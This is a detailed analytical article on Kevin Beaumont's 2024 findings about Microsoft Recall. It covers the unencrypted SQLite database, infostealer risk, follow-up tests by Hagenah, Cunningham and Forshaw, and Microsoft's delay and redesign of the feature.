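# Kevin Beaumont's 2024 findings on the security of Microsoft Recall

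## What Microsoft announced in May 2024 and Beaumont's first objections

At the end of May 2024, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote about Recall, a feature Microsoft was about to add to Windows 11, in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*. He reported that Recall used an ordinary file on the PC to keep a plain-text record of almost everything a user had seen on screen. He found that malware running as that user could copy the file within seconds, although Microsoft had told the BBC that a hacker would first have to get hold of the machine, unlock it and sign in.

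Beaumont writes about security on his blog, DoublePulsar, and on the social network Mastodon. He joined Microsoft in 2020 and spent nearly a year there as a senior threat intelligence analyst, according to Slashdot's *Is the New 'Recall' Feature in Windows a Security and Privacy Nightmare?*, which cited his LinkedIn profile and blog. By May 2024 he was director of emerging threats at the Arcadia Group, according to ITPro's *New Microsoft Recall feature is a 'security nightmare'*. Beaumont answered the suggestion that he was a former employee with a grudge by saying he had praised Microsoft on his blog that month for making security its top priority.

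### The announcement of 20 May

Microsoft presented Recall at its Redmond campus on 20 May 2024, together with the Copilot+ PC, its name for a new class of PCs with a chip fast enough to run AI models on the machine itself. Recall was meant to solve a problem that Nadella and Mehdi (2024) described in *Introducing Copilot+ PCs*: people can search millions of documents on the internet in under a second but still fail to find a file they had open a few days ago.

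Carolina Hernandez, who led the product team, demonstrated Recall. She typed "blue dress" and got back the dresses she had looked at while browsing over several weeks. A longer description turned up a pantsuit that her family had discussed in a Discord chat about three weeks earlier. To find a lost presentation, she needed to remember only that one slide had a purple chart. Recall had kept the Discord chat, a private family conversation in an app that Microsoft does not own, without anyone choosing to save it.

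Recall takes a picture of the screen, which Microsoft calls a snapshot, every five seconds while the screen keeps changing, according to Microsoft's support page. Software on the PC then extracts the text from the image by optical character recognition (OCR), and the user can search text and pictures in plain language. For example, someone who forgot where they saw a recipe can type "goat cheese pizza". *New Windows AI feature records everything you've done on your PC*, published by Ars Technica on the day of the announcement, reported that on a PC with 256 gigabytes of storage, Recall set aside 25 gigabytes by default, enough for about three months of snapshots. Once the space filled up, Recall deleted the oldest snapshots first.

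Microsoft planned to ship a preview on 18 June, the day the first Copilot+ PCs went on sale, according to Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot+ PCs*. It described Recall to the press as an "optional experience", which was true in the sense that people could turn it off. A spokesperson told Meyer (2024), in *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows' incoming Recall AI feature*, that buyers could opt in or out from the start. But a buyer who never clicked through to the Recall settings would have snapshots saved automatically, Meyer found. (Microsoft later reversed this and made Recall opt-in.)

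### What Microsoft promised about the data

At the launch, Nadella and Mehdi promised to keep Recall's index "private and local and secure on just the device" and not to train any AI models on it. At the end of May, Beaumont agreed that Recall processed the data on the PC, and he counted this among Microsoft's smart decisions. But he objected that the promise addressed only concerns about Microsoft's servers, while he was worried about criminals with software on the user's own machine.

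Microsoft's website also described the snapshots as encrypted and accessible only to the person whose profile was signed in to the device. For business customers, Microsoft's *Accelerating innovation* (2024) said that the security processor and other protections in a Copilot+ PC would guard Recall content, among other things. It also described a setting that IT departments could use to stop Recall from saving any snapshots.

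A day or two later, after critics called Recall a potential "privacy nightmare", Microsoft gave the press a statement. The BBC's *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots* reported from it that a would-be hacker would need physical access to the device, and would have to unlock it and sign in, before reaching any saved screenshots. Meyer printed more of the statement on 22 May. Just before the part about physical access, Microsoft wrote that the security of Recall data was "the same as for anything on the endpoint", meaning the user's PC. The two claims are hard to reconcile. Malware steals ordinary files from PCs every day without physical access, so if Recall data had only the protection of an ordinary file, a thief would not need physical access to steal it.

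In June, the security journalist Krebs (2024) reported an even stronger version of the assurance, that attackers who had already hacked a Copilot+ PC could not get the Recall data off it.

Microsoft acknowledged some of Recall's limits, warning in its FAQ that the feature would not hide passwords or financial account numbers that appeared on screen. Recall would skip private browsing windows in Microsoft's Edge browser, as well as copy-protected video. Users could exclude particular apps and websites, pause the recording, or delete what it had saved.

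The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2024), said it was "making enquiries with Microsoft" about the safeguards for users' privacy, and its Irish counterpart told Meyer that it had done the same. The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) credited the regulator's work with changes to Microsoft's generative AI products but did not name Recall.

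### Why disk encryption does not stop malware

Whether Microsoft's assurances could hold depends on how Windows treats files. A woman might read her bank statement in a browser, close the tab, and that evening install a free game with hidden malware.

The game runs with her rights, because Windows lets a program do roughly what the person who started it may do. A program with ordinary user rights (a user-level process) can therefore open her documents and photos. A program needs administrator rights to change Windows itself or, normally, to open files belonging to someone else who uses the same PC. The malware in the game doesn't need them to open her own files.

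Her disk is encrypted, but that doesn't help her here. Encryption at rest prevents a thief who steals the laptop while it is switched off from reading its contents. Once she has signed in, Windows decrypts each file whenever one of her programs opens it, because otherwise her word processor could not display her letters. Windows also decrypts the file when the game opens it.

This malware is an infostealer, a program that automatically copies passwords and other valuable data and sends them to criminals. Beaumont explained that the criminals have too many victims to look at each one by hand, so they let the software scrape whatever it can find, and then they resell the results in online marketplaces. Infostealers usually target the passwords saved in a browser.

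Without Recall, an infostealer gets the passwords a user has saved and perhaps some documents, but not a bank statement she only looked at. With Recall running, a picture of the statement is on the disk, and its text, including the account number, is in the Recall database. Beaumont soon established that this database was in SQLite, a common format that keeps a whole database in one ordinary file. Free tools can open such a file unless its maker has added further protection. This made the database a convenient target for infostealers. Willison (2024), a software developer who summarised the finding on 1 June, pointed out that malware could now go after a single file.

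Encryption at rest still protects the data on a stolen laptop, and Microsoft's statements about physical access, unlocking and signing in fit that case well. They did not cover malware running while the owner is signed in and using the PC.

### What Beaumont objected to before he had the software

Beaumont's first Mastodon post on Recall called it "essentially an infostealer" that Microsoft had decided to build into Windows and enable by default. He wrote the post between 20 and 22 May, since it appears in his chronological thread before his link to the BBC story. He had not yet used the software and was relying on his knowledge of malware and on Microsoft's FAQ, from which he quoted the warning about passwords and account numbers. He wrote that infostealers such as Redline used to take the browser's password store, but thieves could now take the last three months of "everything you've typed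 and viewed in one database".

His first blog post on the subject, *How the new Microsoft Recall feature fundamentally undermines Windows security*, was out by 22 May, when the security and privacy blogger Alec Muffett linked to it. It made the same case at more length. According to TechFinitive's *Microsoft Recall*, Beaumont argued that keeping the data on the PC made the security problem worse, and that AI had already made the data searchable for a thief. He called Recall "a new security nightmare" and predicted that it would "undoubtedly" increase fraud against consumers. Muffett thought Recall a fragile proposition but did not believe the idea was inherently disastrous.

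Beaumont's comparison of Recall to an infostealer was partly right. Recall would gather the data but not send it anywhere, so a criminal would still have to get malware onto the PC to fetch it. The three months he cited matched the storage figure Microsoft had published. "Everything you've typed" went further than the documentation supported, since a snapshot holds only what the screen showed, and most sites display a password as a row of dots. Microsoft made roughly this point in its FAQ when it warned especially about sites that don't mask password entry. Beaumont's claim that fraud would increase was a prediction about a product nobody had bought yet.

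Some people objected online that a PC with malware on it is lost anyway, so Recall changes little. Beaumont replied at the end of May that what matters is how much there is to steal, which seems right as far as it goes. An infostealer can only copy what is on the disk. Most of what people look at was never saved there before Recall, which stored it and kept it for months.

The documents did not show whether Microsoft had blocked user-level processes from reading the database. If it had, an infostealer running as the user could not have stolen the data, and Beaumont's main objection would have failed. Nothing Microsoft had published by 22 May described such a protection. A press statement that Recall data had the same security as anything else on the PC suggested there was none, but this was an inference from the statement's wording.

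Others who read the same material worried more about people than about malware. Jen Caltrider, who led a privacy team at Mozilla, told the BBC that anyone who knew a user's password could now see that user's history in more detail. Eva Galperin, a cybersecurity expert whom Meyer quoted, said she had "some news for Microsoft about how domestic abuse works." A partner who knows the PIN would have no trouble getting physical access to the computer.

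After the BBC story, but before he reported having the software, Beaumont said Recall would be on by default on business PCs that companies manage through Intune, Microsoft's administration service. He also wrote that users could block websites from Recall only in Edge, and that it recorded Firefox and the privacy browser Tor even in private mode. He did not explain how he knew this about the browsers. The browser complaint is now outdated, because a version of Microsoft's support page edited after the launch lists Firefox, Chrome and Opera among the browsers in which Recall can block websites and leave out private windows.

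Beaumont made his remark about AI safety slightly later than the comments he based on documentation alone. In his thread, it comes after the post announcing that he had the software and just before the one in which he had Recall fully working, which puts it in the last ten days of May. He wrote that anyone who wanted to know where technology companies stood on AI safety should know that Recall would not record copy-protected films but would record financial records and WhatsApp messages, because "corporate interests were prioritised over user safety." By AI safety he meant whether a company builds an AI product so that it doesn't expose the people who use it.

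Beaumont had the facts right, and Microsoft's own documentation confirmed them. But Recall's omission of copy-protected films is poor evidence that Microsoft deliberately chose Hollywood over bank customers. Windows generally cannot capture such films, because the graphics hardware decrypts and displays them without giving the rest of the system a readable copy. Ordinary screenshots of them come out blank for the same reason. The omission is better evidence that film studios had long since secured technical protection against screen capture, and that Microsoft was preparing to switch on a feature that captured the screen all day without comparable default protection for bank statements or private messages.

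The line news reports quoted most, that Recall was the "dumbest cybersecurity move in a decade", also dates from after Beaumont had the software. Slashdot was quoting it by 2 June. By then he had been using Recall for about a week, on a PC without the special AI chip, and had copied his own Recall database off the machine.

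## What Beaumont tested and what he reported

Beaumont wrote his blog post as short answers to a series of questions, many of them objections he had seen online. Some answers describe things he had done on his own PC. In others, he said he could do something but withheld the method, or he predicted what criminals would do once people owned the machines.

### The software and the machine

Beaumont tested a pre-release version of Recall on an unsupported PC. He announced on Mastodon that he had the software and, a few posts later, that he had it fully working without a neural processing unit (NPU), the AI chip in a Copilot+ PC. He published the blog post about a week after that. He did not name the PC or the Windows build. Others who tried Recall in the following days used Arm PCs or rented a virtual machine from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to heise online's *First experiences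 with Recall*, this required a preview build of Windows, a free tool and more than two gigabytes of extra AI data.

The missing chip made some parts of Recall work badly. heise online often waited several seconds for search results, although Beaumont called the search "really fast". In *Forensic applications of Microsoft Recall*, Stanford, Khatri and Moore (2024) of the security firm CyberCX reported that they looked at pictures of puppies and then searched for "dogs", but Recall did not find them. They suspected that their unofficial installation was the cause.

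Beaumont's main findings were about where Recall stored its data and who could read it, so they didn't depend on the quality of the search. His test set-up would affect them only if Microsoft planned to protect the files better on the finished machines. Cunningham asked the company whether buyers would get the same version, but had received no reply when *Windows Recall demands an extraordinary level of trust that Microsoft hasn't earned* was published. Shortly before the planned launch, Beaumont wrote, without giving details, that Copilot+ PCs did have some extra hardening but that it was "still easily bypassable", and that programs could still read the database on them.

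### From the screen to the database

Recall saved its screenshots in the user's profile folder, where Windows keeps a person's documents and program settings. Software that ran entirely on the PC, despite its Azure name, wrote the text extracted from the screenshots to the SQLite database in the same folder. Beaumont found that the database held this text in plain form, ordered by application.

Stanford and colleagues opened the same kind of database a few days later and described its tables. One table held the text from each snapshot. Others recorded which program had opened which window, the window's title and how long it had been open. Each snapshot's entry also included an identifier for the matching image, an ordinary JPEG file. In the earlier example of the woman who read her bank statement and closed the tab, anyone with a copy of this data could search for the bank's name and find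 the text of the statement, the time she read it and a picture of the page.

Beaumont wrote that the database also held "every user interaction", such as minimizing a window. The tables support the narrower claim that Recall kept a detailed log of someone's working day, but not a record of every click. Securelist's *The king is dead, long live the king!*, a later article from the security company Kaspersky, reports that the 2024 version logged windows opening, moving, changing size, coming to the front and closing.

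Beaumont added that other companies' apps could both add data to Recall and view what it had stored. Microsoft did document a way for apps to add data, so that a word processor, for example, could record where the writer had stopped. Microsoft said it would provide more information later about using this with Recall.

### Copying the data off the PC

Soon after he got the software, Beaumont wrote on Mastodon that a program running as the user could open the database, and that stealing it "100% does not need physical access". By the time of the blog post, he had automated copying his own Recall database to another machine and had built a website where he could upload a database and search it immediately. In a post on X, reproduced in *Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall* (mjtsai, 2024), he answered the question of how hackers would get the data out: "Very easily, I have it automated."

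This is his strongest result. One counterexample was enough to refute Microsoft's statement about physical access, so it matters little that the data was his own.

Beaumont also disputed Microsoft's statement that only the user could reach the data. He wrote that he could demonstrate another account on the same PC opening the database. He didn't say in the text whether that account had administrator rights. Such access would be normal for an administrator, but if an ordinary account could open the database, the usual separation between users had failed.

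In another test, Beaumont ran an off-the-shelf infostealer on a PC with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, the company's security service for businesses. Defender detected the infostealer but took more than ten minutes to start removing it automatically. By then, he wrote, his Recall data was "already long gone".

He reported this in one sentence, without naming the infostealer, describing Defender's settings or saying how many times he ran the test. He also wrote in the post that criminals could easily modify existing infostealers to support Recall, so it isn't clear whether he had modified the one he tested. The test is good evidence that Defender can recognise malware but act too late to save the data. It doesn't show how often that would happen, and a company with stricter settings might have blocked the program outright.

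### How long the theft would take

Recall's data took up so little space that it could be stolen quickly. Beaumont put the data from several days of work at about 90 kB, and said a thief with an average broadband connection could take several months' worth in a few seconds.

"Several days" is vague, so this calculation is only an illustration. If 90 kB covers five days, Recall adds 18 kB a day, or about 1.6 MB in 90 days. Sending that much data (13 megabits) takes 1.3 seconds at 10 megabits per second.

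The 90 kB looks small for a record of everything on a screen. Beaumont said in the same answer that the database "compresses well", so he was probably giving its compressed size. Securelist counted 20 tables in the main database, and SQLite normally gives each table at least 4 kB, so even an empty database would take up about 80 kB uncompressed. He may also have used the test PC lightly. Uncompressed, 18 kB is only about 3,000 words of English, and even several times that would be little for a day in which someone reads email and documents for a living. A busy PC could well produce far more text, but his conclusion would hold even with a hundred times as much data, because the upload would take a little over two minutes and Defender needed more than ten.

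None of this includes the images. Cunningham's screenshots, from a fairly high-resolution screen, were 500 or 600 kB each, so one image takes up more space than several days of Beaumont's text. At 10 megabits per second, the 25 gigabytes that Recall set aside on a small disk would take about five and a half hours to send. A thief would therefore take the text first and use it to choose which images to copy. heise online described how criminals could use this method to find online banking screenshots and judge from the balance whether a victim was worth more effort.

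### What Recall kept

Beaumont confirmed that Recall saved financial information, as Microsoft had warned. It also kept emails and WhatsApp, Signal and Teams messages after the user had deleted them, as well as messages the sender had set to disappear. An app can delete its own copy of a message, but Recall had already saved a picture of the screen and the text from it. The user would have to remember to delete those snapshots separately in Recall. The sender of a disappearing message had no way to remove them and might not know that the recipient had Recall.

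The results for private browsing are less clear. Beaumont wrote that Recall left out private windows in Edge but not in Chrome, Firefox or Tor. However, OSnews' *Microsoft Recall takes constant screenshots of everything you do* reported in May that, according to Microsoft's documentation, Recall would skip private sessions in all Chromium-based browsers, including Chrome. Beaumont did not describe how he had tested Chrome. The preview may not have matched the documentation, or he may have been thinking of Recall's website blocking, which then worked only in Edge.

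Even the exception for Edge was incomplete. When Stanford and colleagues opened a private Edge window, Recall cut it out of the snapshot and showed whatever was underneath. But the log still recorded changes to the window's title, and a web page's title often reveals its subject.

In early June Beaumont added that the user, or any software running as the user, could change the extracted text and swap the screenshots, and that Recall kept no log of who had read or altered anything. An intruder who could edit the database could therefore change the evidence of what they had done, or plant something to incriminate the owner. This makes Recall less reliable for the use Stanford and colleagues expected, which was to help investigators reconstruct an intruder's actions on a PC, including the commands typed and the results.

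### "Typed" and "indefinitely"

Recall didn't work as a keylogger, a program that records each key as the user presses it, whether or not anything appears on the screen. Neither Stanford and colleagues nor Securelist described any table of keystrokes. However, the title of Beaumont's blog post included the phrase "everything you've ever typed or viewed", and in his answer about size he wrote that a thief could take "key presses". Krebs also reported that security experts had dismissed Recall as a "fancy keylogger".

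Typed text usually does appear on the screen, though, and Recall could read it there. When Stanford and colleagues ran commands in a terminal window, the database held both the commands and the computer's replies in searchable form. To test masked text, heise online logged in to Nextcloud, a file-sharing service, while Recall was running. The site masked the password, and Recall's text showed only asterisks or dots.

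"Key presses" is wrong, and "typed" is accurate only for text that was legible when Recall took a snapshot, which excludes anything typed and deleted between two snapshots. "Everything" is too strong for the same reason, since Stanford and colleagues found that Recall caught much of their activity but not every small change.

Beaumont also wrote that a deleted message "stays in the database indefinitely". He could not have observed this after one week, because the store would normally take months to fill. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the three months given in his first post, and with the fact that Recall deleted the oldest snapshots when its space filled up. The three months applied only to the smallest disks. Microsoft's *Manage Recall* gives default limits of 75 gigabytes on a 512-gigabyte disk and 150 gigabytes on a disk of one terabyte or more. Beaumont told a reader in June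 that 150 gigabytes was enough for "well over 6 months" of screenshots. Microsoft's ratio of storage to time would make it about a year and a half.

"Indefinitely" is fair if it means that Recall set no date for removing the copy and did not remove it when the user deleted the original, but misleading if readers took it to mean forever. Microsoft did not say in *Manage Recall* whether the extracted text was deleted with the old snapshots, so the text may have lasted longer than the pictures. Users could later choose a limit of 30, 60, 90 or 180 days, or no time limit, according to *Change Maximum Storage Size for Recall Snapshots in Windows 11*, a guide on a Windows users' forum.

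### Claims without published details

Of the claims Beaumont left unexplained, the most important was about administrator rights. He had posted a TikTok video in which two Microsoft employees opened the folder containing the Recall database, and Windows displayed a User Account Control prompt, which asks for permission before a program gets administrator rights. A reader could reasonably conclude that malware would also have to get past that prompt.

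Beaumont replied that Microsoft does not treat the prompt as a security boundary, a separation it commits to defending, and that, according to Microsoft, normal users do run as administrators. He also wrote that "you don't even need to be an admin to read the database", with the explanation to follow in a later blog post.

The first two replies are enough for many home PCs. The third matters most in companies, where staff often have no administrator rights and the IT department relies on that. Beaumont had said on Mastodon that he could read the database as the user, without SYSTEM, the most powerful account in Windows. But a program without SYSTEM rights can still have administrator rights, so this didn't establish that ordinary rights were enough. He also didn't say in the blog post which rights his copying program had used. His test showed that software could send the data away without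 anyone touching the PC. At that point, readers had only his word that software with ordinary rights could do it, and others soon disputed that claim.

Beaumont did not publish the "two lines of code" mentioned in his title. Android Authority's *This tiny script extracts passwords from Windows' new Recall feature* (2024) reported that TotalRecall, a public extraction tool released a few days later, was 171 lines long. The two figures are compatible because TotalRecall also searches the data and writes a summary, whereas copying a folder from a known location takes very little code. Neither figure matters much, since a thief needs to write the program only once.

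Beaumont also said in June that he could turn Recall on remotely, on a PC without Copilot+ hardware, and that he had found a way to hide its taskbar icon. If so, someone who had declined Recall could still end up with it, and a stalker or malware could collect a history that didn't exist before the attack. He published no method for this either.

### What he predicted

Beaumont expected criminals to adapt their infostealers to take Recall data. This was a reasonable prediction, since he had already automated extracting that data in about a week.

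Beaumont's larger prediction was of "AI powered super breaches". Staff at an insurance company, for example, view customer records all day. With Recall running, their PCs would fill up with copies of those records, and infostealers on enough PCs could gather them into a large collection of customer data. The thieves would not have to break into the insurer's servers, and the insurer might not notice. Because Recall stored text from every application in the same structure, the thieves also would not need to learn how each insurer's software kept its data. Beaumont thought the online markets that now sell stolen passwords would soon sell this kind of data too.

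Each step is plausible, but the prediction depends on many PCs having Recall switched on in places that handle customer data. Companies could turn it off on their own machines, but they had less control over employees' home PCs. In another of Beaumont's examples, a company removes its files from a departing employee's personal laptop, but Recall still has months of screenshots of those files. No one could test any of this before the machines went on sale.

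Beaumont was less careful about motive. In the post on X he wrote that Microsoft would "deliberately set cybersecurity back a decade", which doesn't fit what he wrote elsewhere at the time. In the blog post he called it "insanely reductive" to see Microsoft as a big, evil company, and attributed the episode to very smart people making a mistake. On Mastodon he blamed middle-aged business leaders who could not remember what they had been doing and assumed everyone else had the same problem. His evidence concerned how Recall stored its data, and it can't show that anyone at Microsoft meant harm.

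### Why he withheld details, and his advice to Microsoft

Beaumont wrote that he was withholding technical details until Microsoft shipped the feature, because he wanted "to give them time to do something". This gave Microsoft about two and a half weeks, whereas security researchers who keep a flaw quiet often wait until it is fixed. Withholding the details avoided giving criminals a ready-made method, but it also meant that nobody could check his claim about administrator rights from the post alone. In early June he linked to a guide for installing Recall on Arm PCs and in Azure, and urged security and privacy researchers to examine it before customers got their machines.

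Beaumont thought Recall could be useful to a small group, such as managers with too much to do, if Microsoft built it with great care and let users choose whether to use it. He advised the company to "recall Recall", rework it and deliver it later, and to review how it had decided to ship the feature. He argued that few customers would complain about a delay, but that customers would be seriously concerned if Microsoft shipped the product as it was or tried to explain the problem away.

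Beaumont reminded Microsoft that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had emailed all staff that month telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Beaumont wrote that people would now find out whether Nadella had been serious.

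## How others checked the claims and why Microsoft withdrew Recall in June 2024

Beaumont withheld his method, but others could soon check his claims. On 3 June, a few days after his blog post, the cybersecurity researcher Alexander Hagenah set up a public page for TotalRecall, a free tool that anyone with the preview version of Recall could run. Others examined the same files and argued about who could open them. On 7 June, Microsoft announced that it would change the feature.

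### TotalRecall and the other tests

TotalRecall finds the Recall database on a PC and copies the data for the dates its user chooses. It can then summarise the data or search it for words. Malwarebytes' *Microsoft Recall snapshots can be easily grabbed with TotalRecall tool* (2024) reports that Hagenah said copying one day of screenshots took at most two seconds. "The database is unencrypted," he said. "It's all plain text."

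People could now check this point themselves by running Hagenah's tool, instead of trusting Beaumont. But Hagenah had also given criminals the ready-made method that Beaumont was withholding. The risk was still small, since the first Copilot+ PCs would not go on sale for another two weeks. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates Hagenah's last change to the code to 8 June, the day after Microsoft said it had encrypted the database.

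Between 3 and 5 June, Ars Technica published a test by Cunningham, who had installed the preview on a Windows Dev Kit 2023, a small Arm computer for software developers. He confirmed Beaumont's finding that someone with access to a user's PC could easily find and read the raw data. The screenshots had no file extension, but they opened in any web browser or image editor. He also noted that an intruder could watch new entries arrive as Recall made them.

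Abidi reported in *Researchers show how an attacker can capture Windows Recall data* that Marc-André Moreau, another security researcher, had recovered a password from the Recall database. The password came from a remote desktop manager, a program that IT staff use to sign in to other computers, and must have been visible on the screen at some point. This is, as Abidi wrote, "a rather specific example", but such a password can let a thief into a company's servers as well as the PC that held it.

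Hagenah, Cunningham and Moreau all confirmed that the data was readable. None of them reported repeating Beaumont's test of an infostealer against Microsoft Defender, so the only support for his finding that Defender reacted too late is still his one sentence about it.

### Whether malware needed administrator rights

Beaumont had written that nobody needed administrator rights to read the database. Two other accounts said these rights were needed, but neither described a test. In Windows Central's *Microsoft should recall Windows Recall*, published by 4 June, senior editor Zac Bowden wrote that the folder "requires administrator and system-level rights to access and edit", although he thought an attacker could easily get around this. On 6 June Malwarebytes wrote that an infostealer would need administrator rights, but that most obtain them anyway.

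James Forshaw, a Windows security specialist, at first agreed with them. Windows gives each file and folder an access control list (ACL) of who may open it. On 3 June, Forshaw (2024) wrote in *Working your way Around an ACL* that Recall's ACL probably allowed access only to the SYSTEM account. He said he had not set up Recall on any of his machines.

Forshaw's post was mainly about a different folder, where Windows keeps installed apps such as Calculator. Windows lets an ordinary user's program list that folder's contents only if it has a mark that Windows gives to packaged apps. He showed that a program without the mark could still access the folder using only the user's ordinary rights.

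On 5 June he added a correction saying he had been wrong to think Recall was secure. Recall protected its files with the same kind of rule, except that it required the mark of a particular Windows component, and a program could get past it in the same way. A simpler method was also possible, because the user owned the files and Windows lets a file's owner change the list of who may open it. A program running as the user could therefore give itself access, with "no admin required".

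Malware could change the rule without triggering a request for administrator permission. But anyone who tried to open the folder by hand was asked for that permission, as the two Microsoft employees were in the video Beaumont had posted. They could naturally assume that malware would trigger the same request, which probably explains the disagreement.

Forshaw explained the mechanism without publishing a test of it on Recall. But Windows lets a file's owner change its access list as a standard feature, and Malwarebytes gave no evidence when it repeated the opposite view a day later. Beaumont was right about the most important case, in which malware runs as the signed-in user and takes that user's own data.

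It is less clear whether one ordinary user could read another's data. Beaumont had claimed separately that a second account could open the database and that reading it did not require administrator access. Cunningham combined these claims, reporting that Beaumont said nobody needed administrator access to read another user's database. In Cunningham's own test, however, the second account was an administrator's, and he had to click through a permission prompt. Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) reported on 7 June that stealing any user's data was trivially easy even without administrator access.

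Forshaw's correction does not support that broader claim, because a second user does not own the first user's files and so could not change their access list in the same way. The claim remains unproven. It would matter on a shared office PC, but less in a home where both partners have administrator accounts.

### Whether an infected PC is lost anyway

Bowden had used Recall for several days and found it impressive. He agreed that Microsoft should encrypt the data, but he thought the outrage "somewhat overblown". He wrote in Windows Central that all of a person's files are readable while they are using the PC, and that most people don't spend their time worrying that malware will copy their documents and photos. A commenter on mjtsai went further, arguing that someone who can open all the files on a PC can also install a keylogger and record the screen, so getting the text of what the user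 saw earlier makes little difference.

The objection is correct about how Windows works. *Recall* (2024), a blog post on the feature's security model, argued that if Recall only added to what a user's programs could already read, it fitted a model that people already understood.

But Microsoft could have chosen a stricter design. The same author pointed out that on a Mac, System Integrity Protection keeps even administrators out of certain folders. People have found ways around it, but it still makes theft from those folders much harder. Windows also had stronger protection for copy-protected films and some sign-in data, but the author knew of no part of Windows that used it for large amounts of a user's own data.

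Beaumont replied to the objection that the difference was scale, because infostealers collect data automatically from many victims. An attacker would have to do a lot of work to record even one victim's screen for weeks and then go through the recordings. Recall would do both jobs in advance on every PC where it was running.

His Defender test also suggests an answer to the point about keyloggers, though he didn't put it this way. A keylogger records only what the user types after it is installed. If Defender removed it after ten minutes, the thief would have ten minutes of typing, whereas an infostealer could copy three months of the user's history from the Recall database in that time.

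mjtsai replied to Bowden that Recall would give malware information the user had deleted, or had seen on screen but never saved. Browsers do keep temporary copies of some web pages, but *Recall* notes that those copies expire and may leave pages out. Before Recall, people could assume that their PC recorded the screen only when they took a screenshot or started a recording.

The same author found one partial remedy in a Windows feature that let apps delete their own entries from the activity record. A messaging app could in principle use it to remove its Recall data when the user deleted a message. But developers would have had to build this into their apps, and about two weeks before the launch Microsoft had not documented how it would work with Recall. Many companies also have a legal duty to delete or correct customer data, but copies could remain in Recall on employees' PCs.

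Patrick Gray, host of the security podcast Risky Business, gave an example that supports both sides. Intruders who attacked central banks through SWIFT, the international payment network, recorded screens to learn how staff made transfers, as Krebs reported. Determined attackers could therefore already do what Recall did, but they had to stay on the machine and wait for someone to make a transfer. Gray thought Recall could speed up that stage.

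Recall gave malware no new powers, as Bowden said, but Beaumont was right that it gave malware far more to steal, which matters more when the theft is automated. It is harder to judge how much extra harm would have followed. A thief with a stolen email password can often read years of messages without Recall. Recall would have helped thieves most with material they couldn't get with a stolen password, such as a disappearing message or a document someone opened once on a work system.

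### What Microsoft changed

On 7 June, Microsoft announced three changes in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on during set-up. The user would have to enrol in Windows Hello, which checks identity by face, fingerprint or PIN, and prove they were present before viewing or searching their history. Snapshots would be decrypted only when the user authenticated, and Microsoft had encrypted the search index database. Microsoft still planned to ship the preview on 18 June.

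The first change addressed the complaint that buyers would get Recall without asking for it. However, one critic quoted by mjtsai objected that the new set-up screen put the "Yes, save" button where people expect "next", so someone clicking through without reading could still turn Recall on. Microsoft said that IT departments could turn snapshots off for employees but could not turn them on.

The encryption addressed the problem Beaumont and Hagenah had found, at least while Recall was locked. Microsoft's post did not explain what would stop malware from reading the data after the user had authenticated and Recall had decrypted it, which was the situation Beaumont had described from the start.

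On the same day, Microsoft paused sending its last group of testers the Windows version that contained the Recall preview. Users on a Windows forum suspected a connection, but Microsoft gave no reason in the notice they quoted.

Six days later, on 13 June, Microsoft removed Recall from the launch. It said it would offer the preview "in the coming weeks", first to members of the Windows Insider Program, who test unfinished versions of Windows. They would need a Copilot+ PC. In remarks that mjtsai quoted on 12 June, Bowden had criticised Microsoft for skipping this step. He wrote that open testing would have exposed the security problems well before release, and that Microsoft had avoided it because it wanted a big reveal and a feature exclusive to new PCs. In August, Microsoft postponed the Insider preview to October.

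Microsoft conceded much more through its actions than in its public statements. In the June posts, it attributed the changes to "feedback" and "a clear signal" that it could improve the safeguards, without naming any researcher or describing any flaw. It came closest to an admission when it said that it had encrypted the search index, which implies that the index had not been encrypted before. It did not withdraw its statement to the press that a hacker would need physical access.

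Some of Microsoft's reassurances also conflicted with the tests. The company wrote that encryption for each user "ensures even administrators cannot view other users' snapshots", but Cunningham had done that in the preview a few days earlier. Microsoft may have been describing the new version. It also listed Defender among the protections that help keep malware away from Recall data, without mentioning Beaumont's report that Defender had acted too late.

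### How much of the reversal was due to Beaumont

Accounts published since then credit different people. Krebs wrote on 11 June that Microsoft's assurances "rang hollow" after Beaumont's blog post, but said the company was responding to "a torrent of negative feedback". In 2026, iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* linked the June 2024 hold to Hagenah's work and did not mention Beaumont in that connection. An Ars Technica report from the same year, quoted in Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*, credited "journalists and security researchers".

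Microsoft's changes offer some evidence of its reasons. Almost any of the criticism could have led Microsoft to make Recall opt-in. People had objected to the default setting and to the danger from abusive partners before Beaumont had tested anything. The ICO had already told the industry to "rigorously assess and mitigate risks" before releasing products, but it did not mention the database in its public statement.

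The decision to encrypt the database is easier to trace, although the main evidence is timing because Microsoft has not published how it reached the decision. Beaumont reported the plain-text file before Hagenah, Cunningham or Forshaw published anything about it. Hagenah then made the problem easy to demonstrate, Cunningham confirmed it for a large readership, and Microsoft announced the encryption about a week after Beaumont's post. Beaumont deserves more credit for the change than anyone else, but it might not have come so quickly without Hagenah and Cunningham.

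Beaumont's part in the delay of 13 June is less certain, because Microsoft was also under pressure over security for other reasons. Its president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress that same day about what SATHEE's *Technology 1* quoted as a "cascade of security failures". The hearing was mainly about earlier breaches of Microsoft's own systems, but its timing would have made it awkward for the company to insist that Recall was ready.

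## The redesigned Recall and the new tests of 2025 and 2026

In June 2024 Microsoft did not explain what would stop malware from reading Recall's data once the user had signed in and Recall had decrypted it. It first answered in detail on 27 September, in its *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). Seven months later it released the redesigned Recall to the public, and Beaumont and Hagenah both tested Recall again.

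### The design of September 2024

The redesigned Recall still takes pictures of the screen and extracts the text, but it now encrypts each snapshot with a separate key. It also encrypts the search index, which includes vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or picture. They allow a search for "dogs" to find a picture of a puppy. Microsoft encrypted the vectors because they can carry private information from the snapshots.

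The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the PC, protects the keys. Recall can use them only inside a VBS enclave, a region of memory that virtualization isolates from the rest of Windows. Neither an administrator nor the kernel, the core of Windows, can read that memory.

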